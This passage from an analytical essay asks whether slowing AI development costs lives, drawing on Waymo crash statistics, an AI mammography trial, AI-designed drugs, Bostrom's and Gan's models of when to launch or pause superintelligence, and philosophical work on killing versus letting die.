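If AI finds a drug a year later, patients get it a year later, however long the trial takes, because nobody can test a drug before someone has found it. Slow rulemaking, by contrast, can make a slowdown harmless, because officials can write rules while engineers write software. Trials and approval limit the loss for other reasons. Where promising drugs are already waiting for money and volunteers, a few more candidates won't help anyone until the queue gets shorter. And if AI only speeds up the search for a drug that chemists would have found anyway, patients without AI lose only the time it would have saved on the search.

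### Driverless cars

Judging whether 80 percent is a reasonable guess requires the sort of crash data that Elon Musk didn't have when he accused journalists of killing people in 2016. The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund. Its researchers studied Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, using crash reports from 2021 to 2024.

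IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. Driverless-car companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage as a crash, while around half of human drivers' crashes go unreported. To make the records comparable, the researchers reviewed 736 crashes from several companies and kept the 22 percent that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo car with nobody supervising it. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

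Deciding which crashes a person would have reported takes some guesswork, and Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that the odd result for San Francisco may come from inconsistencies in that measure. The headline's complaint that human drivers set too low a bar is also fair, because the average includes people who are drunk or half asleep. A robotaxi therefore prevents fewer crashes than the average suggests when it replaces a careful, sober driver, and more when it replaces a drunk one.

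Waymo was also the only company to disclose its mileage. Cruise, a competitor, had 50 crashes serious enough to count, but without its mileage, nobody outside the company can say whether that is many or few. The good results therefore apply only to Waymo's cars. They also don't apply to driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot, which IIHS warns have their own risks because supervising a machine is monotonous and many drivers trust it too much.

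Waymo's own researchers reached similar results in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. According to Human Progress, a website that collects good news about living standards, the paper found 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92 percent fewer crashes involving pedestrians than the human benchmarks.

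By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, which amounts to 55 fewer of these serious crashes. Waymo is reporting on its own product, but it publishes a list of the crashes so that others can repeat the analysis, and it adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

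Waymo's 271 million miles are too few to measure its effect on deaths. At the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be in crashes that killed about three people over that distance, and chance alone could double that number or reduce it to zero. The 80 percent in the worked example is therefore extrapolated from injuries. This is reasonable, since Waymo's advantage over human drivers is even larger in serious crashes than in minor ones, but the figure also depends on its cars doing as well on motorways and icy country roads as they do in the cities it has chosen. Americans drove more than 12,000 times as far in 2025 as Waymo has ever driven.

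People were arguing about when to allow driverless cars well before this evidence existed. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, published *The Enemy of Good*, a model of road deaths under different rules. One rule allowed sales once the cars were 10 percent safer than the average human driver, while stricter rules required them to be 75 or 90 percent safer. The permissive rule could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Kalra calls waiting for flawless cars "a clear example of the perfect being the enemy of the good". She and Groves found no long-run scenario in which waiting reduced deaths, and in some it led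 to more than half a million additional deaths.

RAND's model supports Andreessen's claim that delay costs lives about as strongly as a model can. But RAND modelled a ban on selling cars that are already safer than human drivers, not a delay to research, and all three rules keep cars that are more dangerous than human drivers off the road. The choice between the rules also matters less than it did, at least for Waymo, whose cars have already passed the 75 percent mark on injury crashes. Waymo's growth now depends more on building cars and getting permission to run them in more cities.

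### Scans and drugs

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. A trial called MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this routine or to screening with AI support, in which software assigned each scan to one radiologist or two and marked suspicious findings. The researchers were mainly interested in interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The number of interval cancers is a better test than the number of tumours found, because a programme can find more tumours just by picking up harmless ones.

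Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the trial's outcome in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 women against 93. The ratio is 0.88, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could easily be chance. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) nevertheless reported that AI had achieved a 12 percent reduction. The researchers had set out to show only that AI was at most 20 percent worse than two radiologists, and they succeeded.

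Other results were clearer. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and did not raise more false alarms. Earlier analyses of the trial, summarised in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, showed that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent and increased cancer detection by 29 percent.

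These results don't show whether fewer women die. Finding that out would take years of further follow-up, and some of the additional tumours might never have harmed anyone. Earlier detection probably saves some lives, but any estimate of D for breast screening today is a guess. The reduced workload might matter more than the detection rate, especially in countries that don't have enough radiologists to screen everyone.

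AI-designed drugs are further from reaching patients. The one closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-Designed Pill Bests BMS’ Sotyktu in Head-to-Head Psoriasis Trial* describes as "designed with AI". In two late-stage trials with a total of about 1,800 patients, Takeda, the Japanese company that owns the drug, found that 71 and 69 percent of those taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 and 13 percent of those on a placebo. The FDA should decide on it in the first quarter of 2027. The drug seems to work very well, but psoriasis causes misery far more often than death, so the drug adds very little to a count of the lives a slowdown could cost.

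Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, would add more. In this fatal disease, scar tissue builds up in the lungs, and existing drugs can slow it but don't reverse it. Insilico Medicine, which developed rentosertib, used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* gives the results of an earlier trial with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, those on the best dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. That is encouraging, but small, short trials often have better results than the large ones that follow.

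Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had taken the drug in the large trial, which will enrol 320 people and treat each for 52 weeks. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Advances in AI cannot shorten a 52-week treatment period, although better predictions might help companies avoid spending years on drugs that fail.

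Insilico Medicine says in *AI Meets IPF* that with AI it now takes 13 months on average to get from the start of a project to a molecule worth testing in people, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for the industry. If so, AI saves between 17 and 35 months per drug. Patients would lose at most that much time without AI, provided chemists would eventually have found the same drug. They might not have, since Xu points out that nobody had connected rentosertib's target with fibrosis before. If AI finds drugs that people would have missed for decades, the loss is much larger.

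### Deaths that AI causes

D has to be the number of deaths AI prevents minus the number it causes. If a product kills more people than it saves, D is negative and a delay saves lives, as the American delay in approving thalidomide did.

The statistics for driverless cars already account for the harm the cars cause. Waymo counts every crash in which its cars make contact with something during a trip, regardless of who was at fault, so its 82 percent reduction in crashes with injuries is a net figure. By Waymo's own rates, its cars were in about 180 such crashes over those 271 million miles, where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. Clinical trials of medical AI can also detect harms. A large rise in missed cancers would have shown up in the MASAI trial, and the rentosertib trial will compare side effects as well as breathing.

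General-purpose AI has no such trial. Families have sued AI companies over suicides that they blame on chatbots, armies use AI to help select targets, and criminals can use the same models as everyone else. But some people have presumably gone to hospital in time because a chatbot told them to. There doesn't seem to be a reliable total for either the harm or the good. Andreessen mentioned only the deaths that AI would prevent. Leaving out the deaths it may have caused is as wrong as assuming that they outnumber the lives saved.

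### Which slowdown postpones which benefit?

Waymo's software, the Swedish scan reader and Insilico's chemistry tools are narrow AI, built for particular kinds of tasks. A limit on training frontier models would not necessarily delay any of them. Waymo could keep adding cities, hospitals could keep buying scan readers, and rentosertib's trial would end no later. The best evidence that AI saves lives therefore only weakly supports the claim that a frontier pause would lead to more deaths.

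Some people propose to enforce a pause on larger frontier models by restricting the supply of AI chips, which companies also need to train narrow AI such as robots, cars and chemistry models. This would make narrow AI slower and more expensive to develop, though less so where the main shortage is of data. A pause could also speed up narrow AI if the engineers and chips that companies could no longer use on larger frontier models moved to medicine.

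Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, and others think that focusing on today's narrow tools leaves out nearly everything at stake. In simple models of economic growth, AI able to replace human workers would make the economy grow at least ten times as fast. They argue that such AI would do most of the world's research, including medical research, so stopping it would amount to halting technology itself. On this view, safety advocates can't claim to support technology with a single exception, just as someone who proposed pausing electricity in 1880 couldn't have.

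If this is right, and general AI would eventually prevent a quarter of the world's 60 million yearly deaths, then D is 15 million. Moving the whole curve back by one year would lead to 15 million more deaths, about 500 times as many as in the road example. A pause today could lead to later deaths even though AI has not yet produced any such cure. Research done in 2027 may lead to a cure in 2040, and a pause could make that cure a year late for people who are still healthy today.

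But the quarter is only an assumption, and no trial or crash record comes anywhere near supporting it or any other figure.

There are also reasons to expect T to be shorter than the pause. Scientists could keep using existing models, which they are far from having exhausted. One critic of Barnett's argument expects the economy to grow by more than 5 percent a year even if AI stopped improving at its 2027 level, because people would still be adapting it to robots and other work. Barnett is very sceptical of this. If the pause did not restrict the supply of chips, they would accumulate, and companies could use them to make up some of the lost progress afterwards. The shortage of trial places would also eventually hold up a large increase in new drug candidates. These considerations reduce the loss, but to put it at zero, a safety advocate would have to believe that general AI has almost nothing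 to add to medicine, or that something else would hold up all its benefits for at least as long as the pause.

Dario Amodei forecasts that AI will bring cures, and he hopes to gain a year or two for safety work. If the cures came later by that much, millions more people would die, and possibly tens of millions. If a single company held back one model for three months of safety tests, the delay would affect hardly any patients, because competitors' models would remain available.

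Stop AI demands a permanent ban on AGI, which has no end date and so no T to multiply by. If AGI would save D lives a year, D more people would die each year under the ban until researchers found the same cures using narrow AI and their own reasoning.

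## What happens to the count if advanced AI might kill everyone?

A slowdown can cause deaths by postponing cures, and it can prevent deaths by giving researchers time to make a catastrophe less likely. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people, or 0.75 percent, die each year, and a one-year delay can't cause more deaths than that. So a one-year delay that lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points prevents more deaths on average than it causes. If AI would eventually prevent only a quarter of all deaths, the threshold falls to about 0.2 percentage points.

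This sum doesn't count how long the survivors live, so it leaves out the best argument for hurrying, which is that a superintelligence might cure ageing and give everyone still alive centuries of extra life. Bostrom (2026) gives the most developed version of that argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He takes a person-affecting view and asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive. The paper shocked some of his admirers because he is best known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity.

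### Surgery and Russian roulette

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to develop advanced AI to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a bypass operation. Without the operation, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and these chances add up. The operation could kill him at once, but if it succeeds he gains many years. He might also wait for a better surgeon, at the risk of dying first. Some critics of AI development compare it to Russian roulette instead, which Bostrom thinks is the wrong comparison because a healthy person who declines to play stays healthy.

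In this analogy, the disease is ageing and all other causes of death, which together kill 170,000 people a day. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. The analogy fits less well because a patient decides for himself, and if he dies on the operating table, everyone else survives.

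Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left to live on average. With it, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, which works out at an average of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

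(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 percent. His general formula also allows life to get better as well as longer:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5 percent) and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. If life after the launch is twice as good, the threshold rises to 98.6 percent.

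The threshold is so high because 1,400 is so large. If superintelligence gave people only 20 more years, for a total of 60, the threshold would be 33 percent. If it cured some diseases but did nothing about ageing, and people gained five years, the threshold would be 11 percent. People who doubt that AI will abolish ageing therefore have much less reason to accept the risk, even if they expect it to greatly improve medicine.

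### How long to wait

Most proposals for a slowdown would delay superintelligence and not forbid it forever, so Bostrom's next model adds time. The catastrophe probability starts at p₀ and falls by a fraction g each year as safety research advances. After t years it is

p(t) = p₀ × e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g)

The average number of years a person can expect to live is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t)) / m₁

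The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. The wait that makes E as large as possible is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting only makes things worse.

For example, suppose the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers it to 18 percent, a gain of two percentage points. During that year 2.5 percent of people die, each of whom would have had an 80 percent chance of living to enjoy a successful launch, so the loss is also about two points. The gain is barely larger than the loss, and the best wait is only eight months.

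The tables in the online forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cover 49 combinations of starting risk and safety progress. These are some of them:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
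| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast progress in reducing the risk both favor an early launch. If a 50 percent risk falls by 1 percent a year, waiting a year lowers it by half a percentage point, while more than 1 percent of the people who would have benefited die. If it falls by 90 percent a year, it reaches about 1 percent after 20 months, and waiting longer can reduce it little further. Long waits are justified when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily. A 99 percent risk that falls by 0.1 percent a year justifies waiting 58 years, and one that never falls justifies never launching.

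Bostrom then allows for people who care less about the distant future. Economists do this with a discount rate, which here makes each year of life count for 3 percent less than the one before. At that rate 1,400 years are worth about 33 years lived today, and 40 years are worth 18. The threshold in the launch-or-never choice drops from 97 percent to about 44 percent. The formula for the best wait becomes

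t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + ρ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where ρ is the discount rate. If a 50 percent risk falls by 1 percent a year, the answer changes from launching now to waiting 29 years. If it falls by 50 percent a year, the best wait stays at 3.9 years. A modest degree of impatience thus matters enormously when safety research is slow and hardly at all when it is fast.

Other adjustments can favor launching sooner or later. With the same discount rate, if life after the launch is twice as good, launching now is again best in the case of 50 percent risk and 1 percent progress. But even if that life were infinitely good, people should launch at once only when the risk is below (m₀ + ρ) / (m₀ + ρ + r), which is 34 percent if the risk falls by a tenth each year. Above that threshold, the better chance of surviving to enjoy that life justifies the wait.

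Bostrom also takes into account that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot. He uses a standard economic formula in which each extra year of life is worth a little less than the last, and he bases how much less on health research. With this adjustment, a 50 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year justifies waiting 8.4 years, compared with 6.7 without it.

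One of his simplifications makes an early launch look better than it should. He has to assume that 2.5 percent of people die every year to get an average of 40 remaining years from a constant death rate. The real figure is only about 0.75 percent, because most people are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. With the real death rate, waiting a year at 20 percent risk still gains two points but loses only about 0.6, and waiting stays worthwhile for years instead of eight months. The difference matters less for waits of several decades, because many of today's people will be old by then. But most of the argument is about short delays, for which the model more than triples the number of deaths.

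### Is it true of "any deceleration"?

Andreessen wrote that any deceleration of AI will cost lives. In Bostrom's basic model, some delay is better for people alive today in 30 of the 49 combinations, counting the one in which never launching is best for them. With the 3 percent discount rate, the number rises to 36. These proportions are a poor guide to the real world, because Bostrom deliberately included extreme values, but a single case in which delay is better is enough to refute Andreessen's "any".

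A defender could reply that people die during every delay, even one that saves lives overall. Suppose launching AI carries a 50 percent risk of killing everyone, and the risk halves every year. If a group of 100 people launches immediately, the expected number of deaths is 50. If they wait the 3.9 years recommended in the table, about nine die of ordinary causes, but the risk falls to 3.4 percent, so the expected deaths from the launch fall by 47, to about three. Andreessen's sentence is true of this case only if we ignore the lives saved, and people don't judge operations or drugs that way.

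If the probability of catastrophe is 1 percent or less, the model's results almost completely support Andreessen's claim. Launching at once is best unless safety research is extraordinarily fast, and even then the best delay is under two months. So his claim depends on the premise that AI is very unlikely to kill everyone, which he didn't argue for in the manifesto.

The timing of a slowdown also matters. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it exists, Bostrom expects rapid progress at first, because researchers can test it and use it in safety work, then slower gains as they solve the easier problems. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent for the next year, and ever more slowly after that. If the risk is 20 percent at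 the start, the best pause after AGI arrives is 9.4 months.

If people could also choose how fast to reach AGI, the best plan in this scenario would be to reach it immediately instead of in five years, and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which combines the fast development accelerationists want with the caution safety advocates want once AGI arrives. Dario Amodei used similar reasoning against the pause people wanted in 2023, arguing that the models were too weak to learn much from.

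Bostrom also considers the case where the risk is unknown but tests can reveal something about it. The best launch date then can't be chosen in advance. It is better to launch early if the system keeps passing tests and to wait if it keeps failing them. Doing so shortens the average wait in some scenarios and lengthens it in others. A company that holds back a model until it passes a safety test follows this kind of policy.

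A particular pause could still be a bad idea. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. Research might move to secret programmes or less careful countries, or into the military if the rules exempt national security. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends. A temporary pause could also become permanent.

He finds a pause by a single leading company relatively attractive, since it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium is more likely to last too long, and a strictly enforced worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, because it would stop AI development everywhere. He concludes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

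### The 97 percent bargain

One reader who commented on the paper objected to a footnote in which Bostrom says the catastrophe probability could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. Killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years would slightly raise average life expectancy, just as in the launch-or-never model, but almost everyone would find it monstrous. The reader argued that a 97 percent chance of killing everybody seems even worse, because there might then be nobody left to have children.

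Bostrom replied that he hadn't meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. The simple model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy up to that level of risk, and it ignores who gains and who loses. He added that killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that letting technology progress is not, even if the numbers are the same.

This is a fair answer about the 97 percent, though his more careful models still allow large risks. The reader pointed out that if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the launch time given by the basic timing model comes when the risk is still 32 percent. Bostrom's distinction between killing people and letting technology progress also weakens the lethal-delay charge. If two acts can lead to the same number of deaths without being equally wrong, then a count of the deaths from a slowdown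 can't by itself show that anyone has committed murder.

People of different ages would also want different launch dates. If safety improves by a tenth each year, Bostrom's basic formula implies that someone with 10 years left to live should accept a launch at a risk of 48 percent, while someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 13 percent. Bostrom says the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to people who are badly off would make the best launch date earlier. But a launch that goes wrong would also kill young people who would have preferred to wait.

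In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström doesn't demand that everyone agree, since that would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Accelerationists could reply that nobody asked dying patients to consent to a moratorium either. So consent doesn't settle the matter for either side, but it does count against a handful of companies deciding for everybody because, according to a formula, people would benefit.

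Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what people want. He suspects that ordinary people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95 percent or even 1 percent. He cites no survey, and terminally ill people might answer differently. But Bostrom's case depends on people valuing the extra centuries highly, and many may not want them.

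Other readers said Bostrom had neglected other routes to a longer life. Tools much narrower than superintelligence might help to slow ageing, and then more people could survive a longer wait for a safe launch. Bostrom agrees with the reasoning, and writes that if people knew ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to put off AGI for 50 years. But he includes this only as a variation and never estimates how likely it is. In his replies he said that progress in longevity medicine had so far been slow, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. If it does, narrow medical AI would save lives directly, and fewer people would die because of a frontier pause.

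### People who don't exist yet

Häggström's other main complaint is that Bostrom counts only people alive today, after years of influential work on the vast number who might live in the future. The paper states this limit, but Häggström calls the statement a "deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown the conclusion whenever someone objects to it. Bostrom did tell other critics that he would not argue that this person-affecting view is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He called it one component of a more complicated view, worth studying on its own.

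Bostrom's disclaimers in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are easy to find, and the paper's full title refers to "Existing People". But he also sums up its practical upshot in a slogan, and people repeat slogans without the disclaimers. He is also inconsistent about how sure he is. In the version on his website, he writes that it becomes "clear" that people will live longer if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but in the forum version he calls this only "plausible".

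In 2003 Bostrom had argued nearly the opposite in *Astronomical Waste*. He took an impersonal view, on which future people count as much as present ones, and concluded that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. If a flourishing civilisation could last a billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of up to 10 million years, or one percent of that time, even though everyone now alive would be dead long before it ended.

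The two papers are compatible because they count different people. On the impersonal view, ordinary deaths hardly affect the timing, because new generations replace the old. Waiting is dangerous because something else, such as an engineered pandemic, might destroy humanity first. Suppose the chance of that is 0.1 percent a year, and use it in place of the death rate in Bostrom's formula. If the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is then about 29 years instead of eight months.

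Even the impersonal view doesn't always favor delay. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* points out that superintelligence could reduce other dangers, such as those from synthetic biology, so delaying it lowers the total risk of extinction only if the risk from AI is high compared with the other risks. If those other risks added up to a 1 percent chance of extinction a year, the best wait in the same example would fall from 29 years to about eight.

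Most people probably don't fully hold either view. Bostrom told his critics that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations, and often leave those generations in debt. One critic replied that governments also make rules about nuclear waste that will matter for hundreds of years, and that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there will be any. This seems right, and even a little concern for future people changes the results. Another reader supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all future generations. On that assumption, if a 50 percent risk falls by a tenth each year, the wait in the basic model roughly doubles, from 9.4 years to nearly 20, and the risk at launch drops from 19 to 6 percent.

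Andreessen can't easily rely on the person-affecting version of the argument, because he wants tens of billions more people to be born. If their lives matter, so does the risk that they will never be born. On Bostrom's earlier reasoning, that risk can justify a very long delay, even counting the patients who would die because of it.

### When a month of pause helps

Bostrom assumes the risk falls at some rate while people wait. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks what people would have to do while waiting to lower it. He models a company that divides its computing power between serving customers, building stronger models and doing safety research. He leaves out ordinary deaths, so his results concern only whether a pause makes a catastrophe less likely.

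Gan distinguishes two kinds of danger. State hazard comes from having a powerful model in operation and grows with every month of use. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. A pause prevents new step hazard, but state hazard continues during the pause, and the company still has to take the same steps afterwards.

A month of pause therefore helps only if researchers learn enough about safety during it to reduce the later dangers by more than the extra month adds. One proposal Gan examines would stop both capability and safety research and use all the computers to serve customers. In his model, that pause would add a month of exposure without making anything safer. An equally long pause that moved the computers to safety research could be well worth having.

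Pausing later has some advantages, because researchers may learn more from stronger models and their findings have less time to go out of date. But a late pause can't undo risks a company has already taken, which complicates Bostrom's advice to move quickly toward advanced AI and slow down near the end.

Gan quantifies this with estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In this scenario, the final stretch, from AI that can do all software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts, takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If all computing power went to safety research, the danger would halve every 2.9 months. This is a fall of about 94 percent a year, slightly faster than the fastest rate in the table above.

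Computing power quadruples every year in the scenario, so Gan's company can pause first and later follow its original development path with a smaller share of its computers. If it starts a year late, it needs an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and can use the rest for safety. A policy of this kind cuts the catastrophe probability from 75 to 8 percent and reduces the value customers receive over five years by 13 percent, even if safety research is considerably less productive than the estimates suggest.

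Suppose a regulator wants to cap the danger at about 1 percent a month and keep the total delay under a year, so that a rival country doesn't take the lead. In this scenario, no policy can meet both limits if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as estimated, so the regulator would have to accept more danger or a longer delay.

If the estimates are right, the delay is an easy choice. Even if AI would have prevented every death, a year's delay would lead to at most 60 million deaths, while cutting the risk by 67 percentage points would save more than 5 billion lives on average. But the 75 percent is the judgement of a group unusually worried about AI, and Gan writes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. Both Amodei's case for slowing down and the number of lives a pause would save or lose depend on that figure.

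## Is it murder to delay a technology that would have saved lives?

Even if both sides agreed on how many lives faster AI development would have saved, they could still disagree about whether the people who imposed a slowdown killed anyone. A death can depend on someone's decision in several ways, and most people don't judge them all alike.

### Killing, letting die and preventing aid

A man who holds a swimmer's head under water until she drowns kills her. If he sits on the beach with a lifebelt beside him and watches her drown, he lets her die. If he grabs a lifeguard who is running to help her and holds him until she is dead, he prevents aid. In all three cases she would have lived if he had acted differently.

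In *Killing and Letting Die*, the philosopher Philippa Foot separates killing from letting die by asking who started the sequence of events that ends in the death. She compares sending poisoned food to a poor country with not donating to charity. People die either way, but only the sender of the poison starts what kills them. Foot thinks this difference matters because people have a right to be free from interference, and overriding that right usually takes a stronger reason than refusing someone help.

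She illustrates this with rescuers driving a jeep to save five people from the incoming tide. If they hear of a man in danger somewhere else, they may leave him to die, because the five would drown if they stopped to save him. But if a man is stuck on the narrow road ahead, in no danger unless they drive over him, most people think the rescuers must stop, even though the choice is still between one life and five.

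Holding back the lifeguard is harder to classify. The water kills the swimmer, as it would if the man only watched, but the man also prevents the rescue. Philosophers disagree about such cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. Warren Quinn and Jonathan Bennett count removing someone's protection as doing harm, while Foot counts it as allowing harm. Matthew Hanser treats preventing people from being saved as a separate category. He thinks it is normally no worse than letting them die, but worse if what the victim needed didn't belong to the person who took it away.

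In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, Jeff McMahan (1993) looked for the rule behind people's judgements about withdrawing life-saving help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells two of his cases. In one, a person jumps from a burning building and an enemy pulls away the net a firefighter has just placed below. This looks like killing. In the other, a man learns that his accountant has misunderstood him and is about to sign away a tenth of his income to save people in a remote village. He stops the payment, and although he too blocks a rescue, he seems only to let the villagers die. McMahan's explanation is that the enemy removed someone else's help, whereas withdrawing help counts as letting die only if the help was one's own and either needed further effort or hadn't yet begun to work.

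By this rule, a company that slows its own research resembles the man with the accountant. It withholds its own help before that help has reached anyone, so at worst it lets patients die. A government that orders a company to switch off a working medical tool resembles the enemy with the net, at least in that it takes away help somebody else provided. If nobody has built the technology yet, there is no help to take away, and a ban is more like holding back the lifeguard. A safety advocate who campaigns for the ban is less directly connected to the deaths than the government is, because legislators have to agree with her before the ban can pass.

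### Flanigan's case against regulators

Officials might say that disease kills the patients and that they merely fail to prevent it. Flanigan, writing about drug approval, gives the best answer to this and the best argument for the lethal-delay charge. She accepts that killing is worse than letting die, but argues that regulators kill. On her account, a killer voluntarily violates someone's right against interference and can foresee the result. A regulator who forbids a manufacturer to sell a drug to a willing, dying patient does the same. Flanigan compares this with a government that causes a famine by seizing and rationing the food supply. Its officials kill the people who starve, even if they rationed the food for some other purpose.

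In her main example, six patients dying of the same disease ask a man called Mark to bring them a risky drug. They know it should cure one patient in six and kill one in six. In fact it would cure Peter and kill Patty. A woman called Gloria delays Mark, and all six die of the disease. Flanigan says Gloria has killed Peter. The drug would have killed Patty if Mark had arrived, but she had agreed to that risk, and none of the patients agreed to the delay. Flanigan gives consent so much weight that she thinks approval rules would be unjust even if they saved lives on balance.

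She does not think good intentions excuse the regulator. A commander who bombs a bridge and kills dozens of civilians is responsible for their deaths, even if he only wanted to destroy the bridge. This seems right, and it shows that an official who uses the law to stop the lifeguard is not just a bystander.

Yet even Flanigan does not use the word "murder" for what regulators do. Metapsychology's review of her book, *Pharmaceutical Freedom*, quotes her as saying that they "wrongfully kill patients". She calls for blame and sanctions, followed by apology, compensation and reparation.

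Flanigan's argument applies to AI that resembles Mark's drug: it exists, a patient wants it, and the patient bears the risk. The argument might cover a ban on an AI scan reader that had proved effective in trials. It doesn't cover frontier AI, because a catastrophic failure would also kill people who had never asked for the technology. Flanigan defends a right to take risks with one's own body. In Cato Unbound's *Respect Patients’ Choices to Self-Medicate* (2017), she upholds that right even where it is bad for people's health, on the grounds that competent adults are generally the best judges of their own wellbeing. That is a reason to let a patient risk her own life, but it doesn't entitle her, or a company acting for her, to risk other people's lives.

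### If killing is no worse than letting die

Consequentialists judge acts by their results, so they give the difference between killing and letting die no weight in itself. The best-known example on their side comes from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones means to do the same to his cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels thinks Jones behaves just as badly as Smith. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, he defends the general claim that killing is not in itself worse than letting die, which he calls the Equivalence Thesis. He suggests that people who feel otherwise may only be expressing prejudice, selfishness or the habits of their culture.

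In a passage quoted on a web page called *doing and allowing*, McMahan imagines having to choose between killing one person to save two and letting the two die. He finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than the entire extra life lost by refusing to kill.

If Rachels is right, it makes no moral difference whether a regulator kills patients or only prevents aid. But this gives accelerationists limited support. If only results count, the catastrophes that a slowdown makes less likely count too, and a slowdown that prevents more deaths than it causes isn't wrong, let alone murder. The view also applies to many people besides regulators. A company that uses its chips to place advertisements instead of looking for drugs lets people die in the same sense, as does an investor who buys a yacht instead of vaccines. If all of them are murderers, the word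 no longer distinguishes people who want to slow AI.

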